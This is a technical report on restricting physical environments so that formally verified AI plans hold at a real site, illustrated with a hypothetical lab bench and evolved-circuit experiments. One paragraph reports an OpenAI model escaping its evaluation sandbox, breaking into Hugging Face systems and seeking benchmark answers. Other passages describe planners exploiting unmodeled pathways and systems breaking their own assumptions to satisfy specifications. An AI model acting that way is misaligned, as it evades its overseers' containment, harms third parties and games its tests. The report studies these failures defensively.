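# Restricting the physical environment so that verified AI plans act only through modeled pathways

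## What a proof about a plan covers, and what it leaves out

Restricting the physical environment is an approach to AI safety in which engineers alter the place where an AI system acts, so that a mathematical proof about the system's plans in a simplified model of that place also holds in the real one. It draws on two older practices, formal verification and safety engineering. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a program or circuit meets its specification. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers. Safety engineering uses guards, barriers and cut-outs to keep machinery within its design conditions. Some researchers now want to apply both to AI systems whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

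### World model, specification, verifier

The main proposal for proving AI plans safe is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a family of designs that share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, used to compute the consequences of an action. A safety specification formally states which outcomes in that model are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks a plan against the specification within the world model and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure. Any kind of neural network can propose the plan, and nobody has to understand how it does so. The network has no direct access to the world, because the verifier must approve every output first.

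Dalrymple and colleagues contrast proof with testing, the usual way of vetting AI systems. Testing covers only the cases tried, whereas a proof covers every case the model allows. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

In the paper's formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next (a set, so that the model can leave some things open). The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. The verifier can produce a proof that failure is impossible, a sound upper bound on its probability, or something weaker, such as an estimate that improves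 with more computation. In each case its inputs are π and m, and the real site does not appear in the formula.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, supports the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme directed by Dalrymple. In April 2025 the programme's stated aim was a "gatekeeper" made up of a formal world model, safety specifications for one application domain and several machine-learning components (ARIA, 2025). By November, ARIA had changed course because frontier AI had improved faster than the programme's designers expected. It chose to broaden its general toolkit instead of paying for specialised AI systems (ARIA, 2025).

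### A laboratory bench

In a hypothetical laboratory, an AI plans how a robotic arm and a set of pumps on an automated bench dispense liquids into a plate of small wells. The world model includes the positions of the arm and the vessels, the volume of each liquid in each vessel, and the temperatures. Under the specification, no well may hold more than 200 microliters, and reagents A and B may never be together in a well warmer than 15 degrees.

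The planner proposes a sequence of steps, such as drawing 50 microliters from a reservoir, moving the arm to well 7, and dispensing. The verifier uses the model to check every state the bench could reach during the sequence. If none of them breaks either rule, the plan goes to the arm and the pumps.

The model omits the vibration of the frame when the arm moves, the radio emissions from the motors and electronics, the power line that the bench shares with the rest of the room, and the staff. Predicting where 50 microliters will end up does not normally require a model of the building's wiring, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not be complete. How much detail is enough depends on the specification and on where the system will run.

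### What the guarantee is relative to

By the paper's definition, the verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". Under a separate clause, the model should include all "potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively. For example, if shaking the bench's frame can put reagent B into a well of reagent A, the model should include the shaking, or at least its result.

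A verifier takes its model as given, so it cannot check that the model includes every relevant condition. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software, but the argument is not specific to software. Whether a model is complete depends on what it leaves out, so reasoning inside the model cannot settle the question. Adding detail produces a larger model, which raises the same question.

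Critics have stressed that a proof covers only what is modeled. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the physical landing on Mars. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply that quotes the passage, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model need not be exact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be correct even if nobody knows the temperature.

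Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch how a guarantee might carry over when the model is slightly wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a verified plan of n steps satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of a thousand steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and about 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which has to come from measurement, experience or engineering at the site, not from the proof.

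### Wrong values and missing pathways

A model can omit conditions at its site or misrepresent them. Krentsel and colleagues treat these failures together when they write of a model that "omits or misrepresents" the conditions of use, but they need to be separated here because they call for different repairs.

Misrepresentation occurs when the model includes a quantity but gives it the wrong value. The bench's model has each pump stroke delivering exactly 50 microliters, so the verifier passes a plan that uses four strokes to fill a well to its limit of 200. The real pump has drifted and delivers 53 per stroke, so the well receives 212. The laboratory can weigh what the pump delivers and replace the single number with a range, say 47 to 53. The verifier must then allow for every value in the range, so it rejects four strokes and accepts three, which deliver at most 159. The proof holds again,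 though the bench loses a little capacity.

Now suppose the pump is perfect, and the planner finds that snapping the arm back between wells saves time. Each reversal shakes the frame, and a few drops of reagent B spill from an open vial into a warm well of reagent A. Every number in the model was correct when the plan began. But in the model, liquid enters a well only when a pump puts it there, and the model's ontology, meaning the kinds of things and quantities it can represent, does not include a frame that can shake. Neither the planner nor the verifier can represent the spill, so widening the range assumed for a modeled quantity would not account for it.

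A modeler could cover the splash, without explaining it, by letting every well gain a few microliters of anything at any moment. But A and B might then meet in any warm well under any plan, so the verifier would have to reject every plan. The modeler would also have to suspect a splash before thinking to add this allowance.

An unmodeled pathway is a real causal route, missing from the world model, by which the system can affect an outcome. The model may represent the outcome itself, such as the contents of a well, or leave that out too. For example, starting a motor may lower the voltage on a shared power line and shut off a freezer that the model doesn't include. The specification cannot forbid that outcome because it can refer only to what the model represents. Other omissions from the bench's model also create unmodeled pathways. Radio noise from a motor can disturb a neighboring balance,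 and a technician who sees the arm hesitate may reach in and move the plate.

Even for a very simple device, an ontology can be complete for one property and omit others. Krentsel and colleagues consider a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Because there are 65,536 possible input pairs and the rules of Boolean logic are fixed, one can certify that the model omits nothing relevant to the sum. But the certificate doesn't cover timing, power consumption, heat tolerance or behavior under faults. Each would require an addition to the model, and each addition could have gaps.

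A model can predict accurately and still omit a pathway, because an accuracy score covers only the quantities the model predicts. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, since errors can enter at any stage from observation to execution.

Gaps in the model matter more because a planner searches for plans that score well in it. Most plans picked at random would never go near a route that the modelers had missed. But if snapping the arm back saves time in the model and carries no penalty there, the search will tend towards it.

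Something similar happened in software in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment where it was supposed to stay. It reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the benchmark's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues trace the breach in part to the same kind of defective model of the environment, because the evaluators assumed the sandbox was isolated when it wasn't. Nobody had proved anything about the sandbox, so this was not a case of a failed guarantee.

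The reply to critics limits the architecture to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. That limit is sensible, but a plan carried out at a lab bench could still have effects through pathways the model omits, such as a splash, a voltage dip or a curious technician, none of which involves new physics.

### Two ways to close the gap

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) designed a safety mechanism for a hypothetical highly capable agent, proved its properties in a model, and then considered what building it would involve. His example was an agent running a car factory. His model left out a pathway, because it treated the agent's computer as a mathematical object that nothing in the factory could damage. He writes that a proof is "a proof inside a model only", and gives two main methods for bridging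 the gap to a real machine, which are to move the model closer to reality or to "move reality closer to the model".

Most work on guaranteed safe AI takes the first approach. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give, from black-box simulators trained on data to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law, and they expect the verified models to require an immense amount of computation. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't contain.

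Holtman illustrates the other course with a bridge. The designer simulates the bridge under many loads and requires the force on every steel part to stay below the steel's strength divided by a safety factor, say three. The extra steel makes the real bridge more likely to keep its designed shape under conditions the simulation did not include. Some of the uncertainty that the safety factor allows for is easy to measure, such as how much beams from one manufacturer vary, but some is harder to measure, such as how wind and traffic might together set the deck swinging.

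The laboratory could make its model of the bench more realistic by adding the frame's mass and stiffness, the damping, and a theory of when an open vial spills. It would then have to measure all of this, and the verifier would have to reason about it. Alternatively, the laboratory could keep the model's assumption that liquid enters wells only through pumps, and cap the arm's acceleration, bolt the bench to a heavy table and put lids on the vials to try to make it true.

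This report is about the second course. A restriction is a physical or engineering measure that removes or limits a pathway, as opposed to a change in the model. It is meant to make an environment assumption true. An environment assumption is a claim about the real site that the proof relies on, in this case that liquid enters a well only through a pump. Mathematics gives a definite answer to exactly when such assumptions let a proof carry over to the real site. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to the idea of restriction in passing, when they remark that engineers have built adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is "known or controllable".

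Restrictions fall into three groups according to where they act. One group limits actuators, the devices a system uses to change the physical world, such as motors, pumps, valves and transmitters. On the bench, this could be a motor too weak to jerk the arm, whatever the software commands.

Another approach isolates the site, mainly by shielding it with physical barriers and filters that weaken signals. In reinforcement learning, "shielding" can also mean a kind of software filter, but here it always means the physical kind. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers a different problem, how inspectors could stop a data center's owner from smuggling data past them. But the carriers it lists (radio waves, sound in air and in solids, power lines, and people with physical access) are much like those omitted in the bench example. Its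 remedies include metal enclosures and power-line filters.

The remaining family fixes the execution environment, meaning the processor, memory, operating system and interfaces on which the planner, verifier and controller run. The hardware is physical too, and a proof about a program assumes that the hardware executes it as written. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. They describe a proposal to build up from sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, including a way to reveal tampering.

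## Evolved circuits that used effects their designers had not modeled

The shaking bench is hypothetical, but researchers at the University of Sussex met the same problem in the 1990s when they tried to evolve electronic circuits. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that starts from random designs, scores each one's fitness, and makes the next generation by copying, recombining and randomly altering the best scorers. Most people who evolved circuits at the time scored them in simulation. The Sussex group loaded each candidate onto physical hardware and measured its output, so any physical effect that improved the output could raise a design's score, whether or not anyone had thought of it. Because engineers have an explicit model of how such circuits work, they can say fairly exactly what the model left out.

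### A chip that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each able to compute any logical function of two inputs and pass signals to its four neighbors. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner with one input and one output, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The input was a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and the circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

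An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. His cells pass a signal on in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and many people thought a hundred such cells could not time them.

The initial population was 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a desktop PC configured the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in shuffled order, while an analog integrator added up the output voltage. The fitness was the size of the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, scaled so that a circuit that copied its input scored zero. The program carried the best string into the next generation unchanged. To produce the other 49, it picked parents, favoring those of higher rank, spliced pairs of strings together 70% of the time, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits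 per string. Thompson ran it for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer, and by about generation 4,100 the output was clean.

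Digital designers model a cell as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1 and affects other cells only through wires. This model holds as long as they follow rules that give every gate time to settle. Physically, a gate is a few transistors that act as a strong amplifier, and its voltage varies continuously. Thompson did not impose these rules, so the algorithm could connect the amplifiers in loops that the logic model does not describe.

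Thompson found another omission when he tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing every wired path to the output let him discard about half of them. A program then fixed cells one at a time at a constant 0 or 1, keeping each change that did no harm, until only 32 cells remained that it could not fix. Some of these had no wired path by which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one made it much worse, although the output of that cell's logic was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their immediate neighbors through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

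Fixing any one of certain cells in the top-left corner harmed performance too little for the automatic test to detect, but the loss was noticeable once the program had fixed them all. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see the occasional spike.

None of this explained how cells that react in nanoseconds could measure a millisecond. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) reports that later analysis pointed to a subtle analog property of the chip, possibly unintended capacitance, that made the delays on internal signal paths vary with the input frequency.

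The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C span that the chip had gone through during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C, the output flickered when it should have stayed at 5 volts, and when he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered when it should have stayed at 0. He also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

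Retellings are often more dramatic than Thompson's own results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes the circuit as working only in the lab's specific temperature conditions. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, wrote that it failed on another chip or another area of the same one. Thompson's figures show a partial loss of performance and a quick recovery, and his 1997 paper includes no test on a second chip.

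A newer experiment gives firmer evidence that evolved circuits can depend on the particular chip they evolved on. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a pulse generator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at a different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the output recovered when the chip cooled.

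### An oscillator that was a radio receiver

Layzell built a test board called the evolvable motherboard, partly because nobody could probe the inside of an FPGA. It is a grid of about 1,500 programmable switches into which an experimenter plugs components. In the experiment he and Bird described, the components were ten transistors, and the aim was a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors. An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal on its own.

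Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded the amplitude of the output, even if the signal was noise. Above 60 Hz, fitness also rose as the frequency got closer to 25 kHz and as it became steadier across 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds. The experimenters had foreseen one signal from outside the circuit, mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, and set the 60 Hz floor to keep it from passing as oscillation. They used a genetic algorithm much like Thompson's, but do not report its population size or number of generations.

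Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but the oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals held steady long enough to earn a good score.

The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 megohms made the input sensitive enough to use it. An ordinary circuit diagram shows neither effect, because it treats a track as a connection and an open switch as a gap. The experimenters confirmed the high impedance by bringing a hand near the circuits. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose as the hand came near and fell again if the person was grounded. This result fits the radio explanation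 but does not identify the PCs as the source. Bird and Layzell report no trial with the PCs off or the board in another room, and they word their conclusion cautiously.

Layzell had earlier evolved circuits that stopped when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because its input gave them a path to ground. In simulation, they worked with a resistor in its place. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. After reloading, they ran whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches closed in the original order, so they probably depended on charge left over from the loading sequence. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by up to 30%.

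### What would have closed these pathways, and at what price

A clock would probably have helped the tone circuit most. If cells can act on each other's outputs only at fixed ticks, with enough time in between for every voltage to settle at 0 or 1, small disturbances from a neighboring cell mostly die out before anything depends on them, and the logic model becomes a fair description of the chip. Thompson remarks that the tone task would be trivially easy with a clock, so the circuit might have needed only a clock signal and some extra cells. Requiring a clock caused more trouble in his earlier work on a robot that had to keep to the middle of an arena. Layzell reports that when the algorithm could choose which parts of the robot's controller followed a clock, it found a controller that needed only 32 bits of memory and a few other storage elements. When Thompson made every part follow the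 clock, the experiments failed.

Another option is to build only from standard parts with known behavior, as chip designers do when they lay out a circuit from a library of tested cells, but the connections between the parts must be restricted too. Thompson's chip already consisted of standard cells, yet the circuit was unpredictable because the algorithm could connect them in ways that the manufacturer had not planned for. Layzell puts the working range of the tone circuit at ±5 °C, compared with the usual range of around ±60 °C for a commercial chip.

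Layzell illustrates the tradeoff with a single transistor, the BC109. Its typical gain is 350, but individual specimens range from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of one specimen can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the circuit will fail if someone fits a different BC109. The usual design needs about four times as many external components, but it assumes only a minimum gain, which nearly every specimen meets.

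Shielding the room would have weakened the radio signals, though the circuits might then have found another source of noise to amplify. It would not have removed the coupling inside Thompson's chip or the oscilloscope, which Layzell had attached himself. It would also have prevented Bird and Layzell's result, which mattered to them because they were interested in how a device could come to sense something nobody had designed it to sense. Bird, Layzell and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) that constraints make evolved circuits more robust but rule out new kinds of sensor.

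Evolution in simulation would have excluded the PCs, the oscilloscope and the soldering iron unless someone had programmed them in. However, Layzell warns that commercial simulators assume conventional uses of transistors, so a search that tries unconventional ones will tend to find circuits that work only in the simulator. When he simulated one of the evolved oscillators with all the unintended capacitance he expected in the real circuit, it did not oscillate.

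A search in simulation is also a better analogy for an AI planner than the Sussex experiments are. Those experiments scored circuits running on physical hardware, so a useful stray effect raised the score directly, and Thompson's run gave such effects about 250,000 chances to appear. A planner that searches only inside a world model gets no credit for radio pickup if the model contains no radio. It would produce such an effect only as a by-product, like the splash from the snapping arm. No one at Sussex checked a circuit against a specification either, so none of these circuits is a verified plan that failed. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary parts in an ordinary room offer pathways that the standard model omits and that are strong enough to determine whether a device works. They are much weaker evidence of how often a planner would encounter one. Bird and Layzell do not report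 how many circuits turned out to be radios.

### Thompson's case for dropping the rules

The purpose of Thompson's experiment was to do without design rules. Designers can't solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit, so they break the system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Thompson thought these rules exist because of human limits, and that an algorithm that selects circuits by their measured behavior doesn't need them. The rules also exclude a great many circuits that the chip could run, including smaller and better ones. His evidence was the 32-cell circuit. He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but he granted that a genius might prove him wrong, and he gave no conventional design for comparison. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had already acknowledged in *Unconstrained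 Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995) that this freedom has some drawbacks.

Someone who wants to prove things about a chip can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that the rules should be kept. The rules may waste silicon, but the restrictions they impose make the logic model true.

Thompson wanted circuits that would work on any chip of the same type. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping this would make general solutions easier to find than specialized ones. Layzell doubted this was wise, because a circuit that must work on every chip and in all those conditions cannot use effects specific to one chip or one set of conditions.

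Thompson and Layzell published a version with four chips in 2000, according to *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a student report from the University of São Paulo by Silva, Floriano and Goldman (2009). The chips differed in temperature, power supply and other conditions, and each circuit's score was its worst result on the four. This time Thompson and Layzell supplied a 6 MHz clock, which each cell could use or ignore. The final circuit worked on all four chips, made no unwanted transitions in 24 hours, and kept working down to −50 °C. It also worked in a standard simulator, with a simple description of each component's delays and no fine tuning.

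So an ordinary model could describe the circuit that had to work under varied conditions. But the clock and the varied conditions were introduced together, and Silva and colleagues do not separate their effects. Four chips are also a small sample, and success on them does not guarantee success on a fifth. The circuit's robustness also made it somewhat slower. When the tone changed, it took several cycles of the input to switch its output, although half a cycle would have been enough.

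## The conditions under which restricting the environment makes a proof hold

A clock makes a chip's logic model hold by ruling out most of the behavior that the model omits. A verified plan needs its environment to be restricted in a similar way. Control engineers have worked out this requirement in detail because they often design a controller on a simplified model and then connect it to a real machine.

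To state the requirement exactly, let s be the state of the real site, including things nobody has modeled, such as the vibration of the bench's frame. Let u be a command from the controller, and let w be a disturbance from outside, such as a dip in the mains voltage or a technician's hand. The site then moves to a new state, F(s, u, w). Nobody can write F down in full, but the bench still behaves according to it. The world model has a much smaller set of states. The function a maps each real state to a model state, here by keeping only the volumes and temperatures. Given a model state and a command, the model's rule G returns the set of model states that may come next.

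### Every real step must be one the model allows for

Call the first requirement the step condition:

a(F(s, u, w)) ⊆ G(a(s), u)

for every s, u and w that the restrictions allow. In words, take any step the real site can make and translate the result into the model's terms. The translated result must be among the states that the model predicted. A model that meets this condition is a sound overapproximation of the site, so far as its own terms can express what happens there.

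Suppose well 7 holds 100 microliters and the controller orders 50 more. If the model predicts a total between 147 and 153 microliters and the drifted pump delivers 53, the actual total of 153 is in the predicted set. The splash from the snapping arm violates the condition because the model predicted no change in the well where the drops landed.

The condition covers a single command, and applying it to each command in turn covers a whole plan. If the real starting state translates into one that the verifier started from, then after one command the real state translates into a member of G, and the verifier has checked every member. The same holds for each later command. This works only if the site stays within the allowed states throughout. A plan that gradually shakes the bench's bolts loose can take the site outside them.

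Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, proved a result of this kind for a broad class of systems and tried their method on a vehicle's path planning and an aircraft landing. They also require that the real machine be able to carry out any command the model permits in a given state. For example, if the model lets a pump draw from an empty reservoir, a plan that includes this step will stall partway through.

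They also proved a converse, that if the step condition fails for even one state and command, some controller's real behavior includes a step that the model rules out. The proof constructs such a controller, essentially by having it issue that command in that state. A particular plan may never reach that state, in which case the gap does no harm. Whether the plan reaches it depends on how someone chose the plan.

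The condition uses ⊆ because the translation often has to return several model states. A thermometer accurate to half a degree cannot show whether a well at 14.8 degrees is above or below a limit of 15, so that well translates into both model states, and the condition must hold from each. Reissig and colleagues show that sensor error belongs in the translation, not in the dynamics. In their example, a controller has to bring the system to state d, but its sensor can confuse states b and c. If the designer models this confusion as real movement between b and c, they can prove that a certain controller works, but in the real system the state can stay at c forever while the sensor keeps reporting b and the controller keeps sending the command that leaves it there.

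Dalrymple and colleagues give nearly the same condition in a footnote defining a sound abstraction. They write f for the real dynamics, g for the model's dynamics and a for the translation, and require that f∘a ⪯ a∘g. Reading each side from left to right, taking a real step and then translating must yield nothing beyond what translating first and then taking a model step yields. Their version uses probability distributions where the step condition uses a disturbance and a set, and it has to hold over the whole state space. At a restricted site, the condition has to hold only for the states, commands and disturbances that remain possible, which can be a much weaker requirement.

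### Harm has to show up in the model

A model can meet the step condition and still be unable to represent the harm. The proof therefore also requires the harm condition, which is that if a real state s is harmful, the specification must forbid every model state in a(s).

The freezer on the shared power line shows why. The translation into the model drops the freezer, so a state with the freezer running and a state with it off become the same model state, which the specification permits. A plan that trips the circuit breaker after its last step can therefore satisfy the step condition throughout and satisfy the specification, yet still ruin everything in the freezer. More generally, *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) shows that a controller that keeps the model inside a safe set keeps the real system inside the set of real states that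 translate into that set. The theorem guarantees nothing more, so it does not rule out harmful states that translate into the safe set.

Learned models are especially likely to omit variables that matter for safety, because training tends to preserve what the task needs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang and colleagues) distinguishes having enough information for a task from having enough for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, MuZero, which plans by tree search, learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing its observations. The same training would not require a laboratory model to represent the freezer if the freezer didn't affect its task.

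The laboratory can repair the gap by adding the freezer to the model and the specification, or by putting the freezer on its own circuit. With a separate circuit, the plan can no longer bring about the harmful state, so the model can stay as it is. But in either case, someone has to think of the freezer without help from the verifier.

### What each restriction changes

We can make the step condition true by enlarging G, the set of outcomes the model allows, or by restricting what can actually happen. Enlarging G is sometimes enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a person as a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the plan against each one. But if a technician may reach into the bench at any moment, that set would include moving any plate anywhere, and hardly any plan would pass. A locked enclosure keeps the technician's hands out, so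 G can stay small enough to be useful.

Each restriction works by removing some of the states, commands or disturbances, or by fixing F so that the site keeps behaving in the way that engineers measured. Five restrictions on the bench might look like this:

| Restriction | What it changes | Environment assumption it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Motor too weak to jerk the arm | Removes violent commands u | The arm's acceleration stays below a set limit |
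| Interlock on the pump for reagent B | Removes a command in certain states | No B enters the plate while it is above 15 degrees |
| Lids on the vials | Removes states s with exposed liquid | Liquid leaves a vial only through a pump |
| Locked metal enclosure | Removes disturbances w | No hand, and only weak radio noise, reaches the bench |
| Fixed controller hardware and software | Fixes F | The controller carries out the approved plan and does not change during the run |

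The classification in the middle column is partly a matter of convention. The weak motor could equally count as a change to F, since the software can still send the command and the arm just responds less. This choice doesn't affect the proof, which needs only the step condition. Fixing F should still be listed separately, because a change to F can undo the other restrictions. For example, if someone updates the motor's firmware halfway through a run, earlier measurements of the machine may no longer be accurate.

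### Proofs that list their assumptions

Engineers write proofs of this kind using assume-guarantee reasoning, which lists assumptions about the environment and proves that if they hold, a guarantee holds too. For the bench, the assumptions are in the table's last column, and the guarantee is the specification's two rules about wells.

The form also lets engineers divide a large proof into parts, where the proof for one part relies on obligations proved for the others. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) uses such obligations to narrow its overapproximations and proves that the narrowed model still meets the step condition. The narrowing is valid because the excluded behavior cannot occur while every part meets its obligations.

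However, an implication guarantees nothing when one of its assumptions is false, because it then counts as true whatever the system does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a system built to the letter of this specification may serve none of them and still satisfy it.

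A system can also satisfy the implication by breaking an assumption itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the players gets injured, and who then injures one. In their formal example, a system must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. A system that never grants anything meets this specification because it makes it impossible for users to satisfy both assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) had already described how a specification can hold vacuously when the system can falsify its assumptions.

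The same problem could arise at the bench. Suppose the laboratory adds the lids to the world model and asks for a plan that satisfies "if the lids stay on, A and B never meet in a warm well". A plan in which the arm knocks off a lid satisfies this requirement, and a verifier that checks only the implication must accept it.

Bloem and colleagues describe a check that would exclude such plans by requiring that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. They consider this rather strong for software synthesis in general, but it is a natural requirement for a physical restriction. The lid should stay on when the arm hits it at full power, and the interlock should cut the pump whatever the software sends. The laboratory then has to establish that each assumption holds for every command the hardware can execute, including commands that no approved plan contains.

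### The bound on total risk

Any restriction can fail, and the chance that one does has to go into the final figure. Let d be the verifier's bound on the probability of harm given that every assumption holds, and let pᵢ be the probability that assumption i fails at some point in the run. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from an identity in probability theory, in which X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument against it is sound:

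P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

For the bench, take A to mean that all the assumptions hold. Then P(X | A) is at most d. P(A) and P(X | ¬A) are at most 1, so the total is at most d + P(¬A). The chance that at least one assumption fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which gives

P(harm) ≤ d + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. If a power cut releases both the door lock and the interlock, the sum counts that event twice, which only loosens the bound.

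Suppose d is 10⁻⁶ and each of the five restrictions fails with probability 10⁻⁴. The bound is 5.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about one run in 2,000. Improving the proof until d was 10⁻⁹ would lower the bound by about 0.2%, while halving the failure rate of a single restriction would lower it by about 10%.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every failed assumption as harm. A lid that comes off during a plan with no fast movements probably spills nothing, and a runtime monitor may stop the arm in time. Ord and colleagues assign a number to the equivalent term, the chance of catastrophe if an argument is flawed. In their example, a report's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the same chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's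 figure. So even if most failures do no harm, the total depends on the quality of the argument and hardly at all on the probability it produced.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. They estimate, based partly on hospital dosing errors, that simple calculations go wrong about once in a thousand times. A machine-checked proof should make calculation errors far rarer, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the model. Restricting the environment is meant to make the model adequate.

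The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. An unlisted pathway can make the step condition or the harm condition fail even if all five restrictions work perfectly, so the bound needs another term for that possibility. Tests of the five restrictions do not measure this term. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for its own flaws, though an independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt.

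The sum also affects how many restrictions a designer should rely on. Twenty assumptions that each have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ give a bound of 2 × 10⁻³, four times the bound for five. Backup barriers are different because the proof needs only one of them to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components that each fail at a rate of 1/n fail together at a rate of 1/n² if the failures are independent. Two independent locks on the enclosure, each failing once in 10,000 runs, would then fail together once in 100 million. If a power outage opens both locks, the rate at which they fail together may be close to the failure rate of one lock.

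### Plans with many steps

If a model errs with probability at most ε per step, Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the chance of n steps without an error gives little assurance over long runs. Even with an ε of 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 37% after a million steps, which a bench controller sending ten commands a second reaches in about 28 hours.

The actual chance of success may be much higher, since many model errors do no damage, but the proof doesn't justify a higher figure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. A run of 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of success, but over a hundred such runs the lower bound falls back to 37%. Shorter runs raise the overall bound only if something done between them lowers ε, such as a technician recalibrating the pumps.

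### What a search does to these probabilities

Both formulas take their probabilities as given. But a probability that a plan will go wrong depends on how someone chose the plan.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans the verifier would accept causes an effect that the model omits, such as shaking the frame. A person who picks an acceptable plan at random runs a risk of 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that these plans score higher than all the others, because snapping the arm back saves time. A planner that draws 100,000 acceptable plans at random and returns the best one will then return a frame-shaking plan unless it drew none, which has a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. With 1,000 plans, it would return a frame-shaking one about 10% of the time, and with 10,000, about 63%. The verifier doesn't lower these probabilities, because it uses the same model as the planner.

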